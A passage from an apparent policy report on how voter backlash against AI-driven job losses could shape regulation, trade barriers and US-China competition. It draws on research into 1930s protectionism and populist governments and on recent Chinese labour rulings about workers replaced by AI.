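Some measures would help both workers and AI safety more than others. If cloud companies had to count tokens for tax purposes, regulators could use the counts to see who was running large AI systems. A data-centre moratorium slows construction in one place but doesn't limit what a model can do. A public wealth fund could even work against safety, because every citizen would own a stake in the companies' growth, and a rule that delayed a new model would reduce the fund's payments to them.

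Safety rules also have support for reasons that have little to do with jobs. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and a warning from Amodei revived the argument about losing control of AI, and Sacchi and Buzzelli note that executives including Altman and Elon Musk called for stronger safeguards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the 2024 safety bill but has now ordered officials to develop new proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Safety rules could therefore advance before any large job losses. Under the Senate draft, Washington would gain the power to block an unsafe model, and states could lose some of their power over how employers use AI, depending on how broadly Congress worded the override of state laws.

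## How could a backlash change competition between countries?

A government that limits AI to protect jobs has to consider how its rivals will respond, and a government whose firms buy AI from abroad may be tempted to blame the seller. Either situation could spread a backlash to other countries. The usual warning is the Great Depression, when governments responded to mass unemployment by restricting imports from one another. Some restricted imports far more than others, and their reasons help forecast what governments might do about AI.

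### Who raised trade barriers in the 1930s?

Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, compared 40 countries between 1928 and 1935 and found that those that stayed on the gold standard restricted trade the most. These countries could not cut interest rates much, because investors would have moved their gold elsewhere. Most governments also believed they had to balance their budgets in a slump, so countries on gold were left with tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls (limits on buying foreign currency). Countries that left gold could cut interest rates, and their cheaper currencies already discouraged imports.

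America's Smoot-Hawley tariff of June 1930 raised the average duty on taxed imports from 40% to 47%, though a congressional committee had settled most of the rates before the slump began. Other countries retaliated. The Cato Institute's *Book Review* of Irwin's history of the tariff reports that Canada raised its duty on eggs from 3 to 10 cents a dozen, and American egg exports to Canada then fell from about 920,000 dozen to under 14,000.

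The general rush to raise trade barriers came a year later, after the European banking crisis of summer 1931. Germany imposed exchange controls, and Britain left gold in September. Countries whose goods were now expensive compared with British ones put up barriers. Within sixteen months, 23 countries had raised their tariffs across the board and 32 had imposed quotas or similar limits. World trade shrank by a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and trade barriers explain somewhat less than half of the fall.

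Exchange controls caused much of the fall in trade in the 1930s. Eichengreen and Irwin estimate that a country whose output was the same in 1935 as in 1929 would have imported about 11% less without exchange controls and 37% less with them.

Governments that disliked free trade might also have been more likely to stay on gold, which would make the link between gold and tariffs misleading. But the link held when the two economists used older facts, such as whether a country had suffered high inflation in the 1920s, to predict which countries would stay on gold. The main exception is Britain, which left gold and still imposed a general tariff of 10% in February 1932. The Conservatives had wanted tariffs for decades, and the crisis put them in control of the government. As in Hungary and Germany, the response depended partly on which party already had a remedy to offer.

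The 1930s suggest that governments may turn on foreigners when they have no better way to help people who lose work to AI. Lower interest rates helped then because many of the unemployed could return to their old jobs once demand recovered. They would do less for a clerk whose work software now does. A government would need money to compensate people like that clerk, so the closest modern counterparts of the gold-standard countries may be those with too much debt to afford it. Applying the 1930s to AI is an analogy, since Eichengreen and Irwin wrote about money and trade and did not discuss technology.

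### Milder barriers after 2008, then a tariff war

In 2009 the two economists advised governments to "avoid protectionism, stimulate", and governments largely did. The G20 countries had promised in November 2008 not to raise new trade barriers. Most of them soon broke the promise in small ways, but Hiau Looi Kee, Cristina Neagu and Alessandro Nicita estimated that new tariffs and anti-dumping duties explained less than 2% of the collapse in world trade. World Trade Organization rules and firms' reliance on foreign parts probably also helped limit protectionism, so we cannot credit stimulus alone.

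The large tariffs came a decade later. Between early 2018 and 2020 the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3% to about 19%, and China retaliated. In April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. American unemployment was close to 4% at the start of both rounds, so neither was an emergency response to a slump. They fit better with the slow political reaction to the China shock, in which a candidate won over places that had lost factories years before.

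David Autor and colleagues found that the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and that foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Residents of protected areas still became more likely to vote for Trump. A government facing AI job losses could conclude that visible action against a foreign rival wins votes even if it brings no jobs back.

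### What populists do in office

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, who measured the far right's gains after banking crises, have also studied populists who reached power. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020. The economists compared each leader's country with a weighted average of countries without a populist leader, choosing the weights so that the average had followed the same path over the previous 15 years. Fifteen years after a populist took office, the country's income per head was 10% lower than the weighted average.

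Under populists, foreign investment also suffered, trade shrank relative to the economy, and tariffs fell less than in the comparison countries. This protectionism was much milder than that of the 1930s, partly because most of these leaders governed while tariffs were falling around the world.

Two other results matter more for AI. Populists did not noticeably reduce inequality, and workers' share of income stayed about the same for roughly a decade. If voters chose a populist because AI had moved income from wages to profits, they would have little reason, based on this record, to expect the leader to move it back. They might also take a long time to change their minds, since populists stayed in power for eight years on average, compared with four for other leaders.

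Funke and colleagues accept that no method can fully separate the effect of populists from that of the troubles that brought them to power. When they moved the start of each leader's term five years earlier in their calculation, they found no decline before the real date, which supports their reading. There were also exceptions to the average, such as Hungary, where growth under Viktor Orbán was still solid when they wrote.

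A forecast for AI must also consider whether votes lead to office. A far-right party that rises from 15% to 21% of the vote rarely chooses the prime minister. Even one that did might not restrict AI, because the radical-right parties that Chueri and Törnberg studied have so far advocated faster adoption. Such a government could promote AI at home and act only against AI sold by foreigners.

### Restraint at home, and the race with China

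A backlash could first affect competition if voters persuaded one country to slow AI while its rivals carried on. Opponents of the limits would then say that the country was giving away its lead, as American politicians already do. In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the president refused because he sees AI as a contest with China.

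The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made the same argument: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) also quotes Amy Kremer, a Republican critic of the rapid expansion of data centres. She wants guardrails that protect workers, but she also wants to make sure China doesn't win. Limits on AI are harder to argue for when even the industry's critics share this concern about China.

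Supporters of limits on AI can also try to slow a rival country. In December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on building advanced models and data centres, and on chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). If other politicians make both demands, anger about AI at home would lead to tighter export controls.

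The argument that a country must not fall behind in the AI race works better against a pause on building models than against rules about using them. Workers lose their jobs when employers use AI, and a country could require employers to retrain their clerks while its laboratories kept building the best models in the world.

Rules on the use of AI have a different drawback, which is that they can send work abroad. Suppose a law stops British translation agencies from using AI, and a job that costs £100 in Britain costs £40 from a foreign agency that uses it. Many customers will buy abroad, and the translators will lose their work to foreigners instead of software. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, people wanted far more protection when jobs moved abroad than when machines took them. Restricting AI at home might therefore lead to demands for trade barriers. This is an inference from answers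 about an invented factory, and it applies only to services that customers can buy from another country, so it would not apply to a hospital or a school.

The strongest objection to the race argument is that China restrains AI too.

### How China handles AI job losses

The evidence on votes after banking crises does not apply to China, whose government does not face competitive elections but does fear protests. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, argues that people accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards, and that mass job losses would break this bargain. In mid-2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu. The authorities then stopped approving new vehicles and expansion to other cities for several months. An industry representative told Scanlon that Meituan, the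 largest food-delivery platform, had limited its delivery robots under government pressure to protect couriers.

Courts and arbitrators have also ruled against employers. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) gives the fullest account of a case. A technology company employed a man named Zhou for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month to check the output of AI models. When the models took over his work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan.

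The case depended on a clause of China's Labor Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The Hangzhou court held that the clause covers events such as a merger or a move to another city, and that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform. It also found the pay cut unreasonable and ruled the dismissal unlawful.

In an earlier Beijing case, a worker named Liu collected map data by hand from 2009 until his employer switched to AI in 2024. The arbitrators reasoned that because a firm chooses to adopt AI, it cannot treat the result as an outside event and pass the risk to its staff. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that the city's labour bureau published the decision as a guide for similar disputes. In June 2026 a Guangzhou court published a similar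 ruling about a graphic designer. His employer had paid 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court ordered it to pay 35,000 more.

These decisions do not stop firms from replacing people. An employer can still retrain workers, move them to a comparable post or agree terms with them, or it can dismiss them illegally and pay compensation. Zhou's employer offered him about a year's salary, which it would recover in little more than a year if the software cost almost nothing. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* similarly argues that employers risk little more than the severance they already owed.

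Enforcement is the other weakness. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, told the radio network NPR that the Chinese state has neither the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously nor much interest in doing so. The same report, Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), adds that one worker who won such a case was 35, which many Chinese technology firms consider too old to hire.

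The central government is moving in the same direction as the courts, but with softer measures. Its five-year employment plan, published in June 2026, orders research into a system to monitor AI's effect on jobs and warn of losses. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan* reports that officials intend to use electricity consumption, social-insurance records and mobile payments as early signals. Such a system could reveal job losses sooner than American statistics, which depend on surveys and employers' explanations.

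In October the State Council, China's cabinet, followed with guidelines containing 18 tasks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The guidelines prioritise AI for dangerous work and for industries short of labour. In labour-intensive industries, they ask officials to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of adoption, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Companies are only "encouraged" to warn affected staff in advance.

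China has therefore restricted some visible uses of AI and made some dismissals more expensive, but it has not slowed the building of models. It still officially aims for 70% AI adoption in important sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* cites Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, who said in March that adoption and capability seemed to rank above preparing for displacement. The Chinese record weakens the claim that competition prevents America from protecting workers, since its main rival is trying to protect its own. It does little to reassure people who fear falling behind during a pause on model development.

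### Taxing, excluding or replacing foreign AI

Most countries buy AI from a few American and Chinese companies. If AI displaced their workers, these countries would lose jobs and taxes on wages, while some of the profits went abroad. Politicians could blame the foreign AI companies, as Hungary's far-right party Jobbik blamed foreign banks for families' debts.

How much of the gain from automation goes abroad depends on the price of AI. Suppose a French insurer replaces clerks who cost it €4 million a year. If several AI companies compete and the software costs €400,000 a year, the insurer keeps €3.6 million, which France can tax. If one foreign company dominates and charges €3.6 million, nine-tenths of the saving goes abroad. The case for economic nationalism is therefore much stronger under a monopoly, and a government that only wants to keep the money at home might do better by encouraging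 competition.

Software is hard to stop at the border, and members of the World Trade Organization have repeatedly agreed since 1998 not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. Governments facing a backlash would therefore probably use taxes on sales, public-procurement rules or subsidies for local rivals of foreign AI companies. Governments have used all of these tools before. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Neither measure was a response to AI job losses.

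Replacing American software with French software would keep profits and taxes in France, but the French software would displace clerks just as surely. Only a tax or ban that made AI more expensive for employers would slow displacement, and it would have to cover domestic AI too.

Taxing foreign AI also invites retaliation. The United States prepared tariffs on French goods in response to France's digital tax, then suspended them. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a similar tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Small countries that depend on American software and markets would find it hard to keep such a tax, even if their voters were angry.

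A further objection comes from IZA World of Labor, which reports that support for right-wing populists fell when countries imported more technology-intensive goods. AI is highly technology-intensive, but the finding may not apply to it because AI competes with a country's professionals for work, which those imports seldom did. The same research found that trade provoked less populism in countries with more trading partners. This suggests that a country that bought AI from many suppliers would be less likely to turn against foreign AI than one that relied on a single American company.

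Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, expects resentment of AI to reshape world politics more than anything else in the coming years, but offers historical parallels rather than measurements. The column raises a useful question about Nigel Farage, who leads Britain's main populist party and presents himself as friendly to business. If AI replaced immigration as his voters' main worry, he would have to choose between them and the companies. He could avoid that choice by blaming foreign AI companies. This is speculation, and nobody can test it until a country has lost many jobs to foreign AI.

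### Could countries agree to slow down?

If the public in several countries wanted limits on AI, their governments could slow its development together, and the argument that slowing down means losing a race would be much weaker. There is some support for this. Majorities in all 11 countries that Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed wanted an independent AI regulator, and the heads of the main American laboratories have said they would accept a coordinated slowdown.

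However, opinion on AI differs widely between China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Steele and Cruz cite a 2025 survey in which University of Melbourne researchers polled 47,000 adults in 47 countries. It found that 69% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The figure was 74% in Nigeria and 30% in Australia.

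Nobody has established why people in some countries are more optimistic about AI than people in others. In data for 37 countries, people were less optimistic where senior professionals earned more (a correlation of −0.44) and more optimistic where junior professionals earned more relative to the minimum wage (0.64). People in unequal countries may hope AI will give them skills that only a well-paid few have now, while people in rich countries may fear losing what they already earn. Steele and Cruz also mention that many Chinese models are cheap and openly available, but they call the reasons a matter of speculation.

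Many Chinese people are optimistic about AI, but they may still worry about their jobs. Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026, and Scanlon cites a 2025 central-bank survey in which sentiment about employment was at a record low. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Someone who thinks AI does more good than harm may still want rules against dismissals, so the 69% is weak evidence that Chinese people would oppose limits.

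Mistrust between governments is a larger obstacle than the gap in opinion. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, collected experts' reactions to the September debate. The experts thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China. Their suspicion is understandable, since a freeze would preserve whatever lead the United States had when it began. Slotkin would combine a pause at home with a pause on chip sales to China. The pause on chip sales makes restraint easier to defend in Washington, but it would strengthen that suspicion and make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

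An international agreement about workers might be easier to reach than one about AI models. Governments could agree, for example, that employers must offer retraining before replacing someone with AI, without having to inspect each other's laboratories or give up a lead in AI. Governments tried something similar in 1919, when they founded the International Labour Organization partly because they feared that better conditions for their own workers would help their competitors. Its first convention limited industrial work to eight hours a day, but Britain, Germany and the United States never ratified it. Many countries shortened the working day anyway, mostly through their own laws and union agreements.

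### The United States, Europe and China

The conflict between protecting jobs and keeping a lead in AI would be sharpest in the United States, which has both the leading AI companies and competitive elections. The parties may divide over it. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects Democrats to campaign against AI because their young, urban voters are more exposed to it. Republicans can present data-centre construction as a source of blue-collar jobs, as they already do when defending tariffs. If he is right, a Democratic government would be more likely to slow AI, while a Republican one would be more likely to combine fast adoption with barriers against foreign competitors.

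European countries mostly buy their AI, which gives them less to lose from restricting it and more reason to resent the sellers. Their existing laws are not always stricter than China's. Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* points out that French law accepts technological change as a ground for dismissal, whereas Chinese courts have ruled that it is not one, although French employers must first look for another post for the worker. Radical-right parties are also strong enough to enter government in several European countries, so a turn against foreign AI seems most likely in Europe, provided that governments are willing to risk American tariffs.

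China makes its own AI, so Chinese workers who lose their jobs to it have no foreign company to blame. The government can quietly slow a robotaxi fleet in one city without falling behind other countries in AI. It would find it harder to choose between protecting jobs and advancing AI if job losses spread from drivers to the office workers and graduates whom its AI strategy is meant to employ. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reports that the State Council is working on comprehensive AI legislation. That law will be better evidence of China's willingness to restrain AI than the court rulings so far, because it could either make replacing workers costly or only regulate how firms do it.
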